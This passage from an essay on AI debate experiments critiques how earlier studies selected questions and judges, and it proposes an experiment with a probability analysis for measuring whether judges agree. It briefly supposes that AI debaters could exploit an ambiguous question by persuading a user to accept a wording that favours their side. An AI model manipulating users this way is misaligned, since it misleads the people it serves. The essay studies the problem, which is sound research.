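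The selection of questions and judges also makes disagreement rarer. Khan and colleagues used only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the marked answer and called it unambiguous. They also narrowed 30 human judges down to 21, partly by how well the judges agreed with one another. Both steps are sensible in a test of accuracy, but they would remove much of the disagreement that researchers would be looking for in a test of whether careful judges agree.

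Some questions were still ambiguous. In the study by Michael and colleagues, debaters rated about 10% of the questions as completely arguable, and the judge had misread the question in 17% of the debates with a wrong verdict. Judges had instructions to choose the answer that the question's writer had marked. This gives an ambiguous question a definite answer, but the debate is then about what the writer had in mind.

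A real user's question has no such author to defer to. Michael and colleagues note that its meaning would depend on the user's situation, goals and reasons for asking. The debaters might need to ask about these before answering. They could also exploit the ambiguity by persuading the user to accept a wording that favours their side. If Eve asks whether a delay is "long", one debater may take her to mean long enough to cancel under the contract, and the other long enough to spoil the holiday. Two debates could then reach opposite verdicts because they answered different questions, without either judge being inconsistent.

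Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that their judges began with no strong opinions, since the stories were fictional and unfamiliar. They didn't test political or ethical questions, or judges who already favoured one side. These experiments don't show whether a debate would lead people like Carol and Dan, who began at 50% and 20%, to agree.

### An experiment without an answer key

Researchers could measure agreement directly. Suppose they choose 60 questions about transport policy. Twenty have known answers, such as whether a past project met its budget, and 40 don't, such as whether a city should build the cheaper of two designs. They recruit 96 judges, half of whom generally favour public spending and half generally oppose it. Each judge gives an opinion on a question, reads one debate about it and then gives a verdict.

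For each question, the researchers vary who speaks last, which of two equivalent wordings they use, and whether the debate has two rounds or six. They run each of the eight resulting versions twice from scratch, and three judges from each group read each of the 16 debates. Each judge sees each question only once. The total is 5,760 judgments, which is practical, since Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments.

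The analysis has to separate the effect of order from ordinary variation between runs. Let $p$ be the share of yes verdicts on a question when Alice speaks last, and $p'$ the share when Bob does. Two independent verdicts from debates in which Alice speaks last will disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and likewise for Bob. If the two verdicts come from different orders, they disagree with probability $p(1-p') + p'(1-p)$. The difference between this and the average for a single order is

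$$p(1-p') + p'(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + p'(1-p')\big] = (p-p')^2.$$

Suppose the shares are 80% and 60%. Verdicts from the same order then disagree 40% of the time on average, and verdicts from different orders disagree 44% of the time, so order accounts for only four of those 44 percentage points. The rest comes from differences between runs and between judges. Comparing judges who read the same run of a debate with judges who read different runs would separate those two sources.

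The same calculation works for wording, for length and for the two groups of judges. For the groups, the researchers can compare the gap between them before and after the debate. If it shrinks on the 20 questions with known answers but not on the other 40, debate is resolving disagreements about facts but not about values. If it shrinks on all 60, the judges may have found good reasons to agree, or they may share a weakness that the debaters exploited. To tell these apart, the researchers could add debates in which one side pads its arguments without adding new points. If the padding moves both groups towards the same answer, at least some of their agreement does not come from the quality of the arguments.
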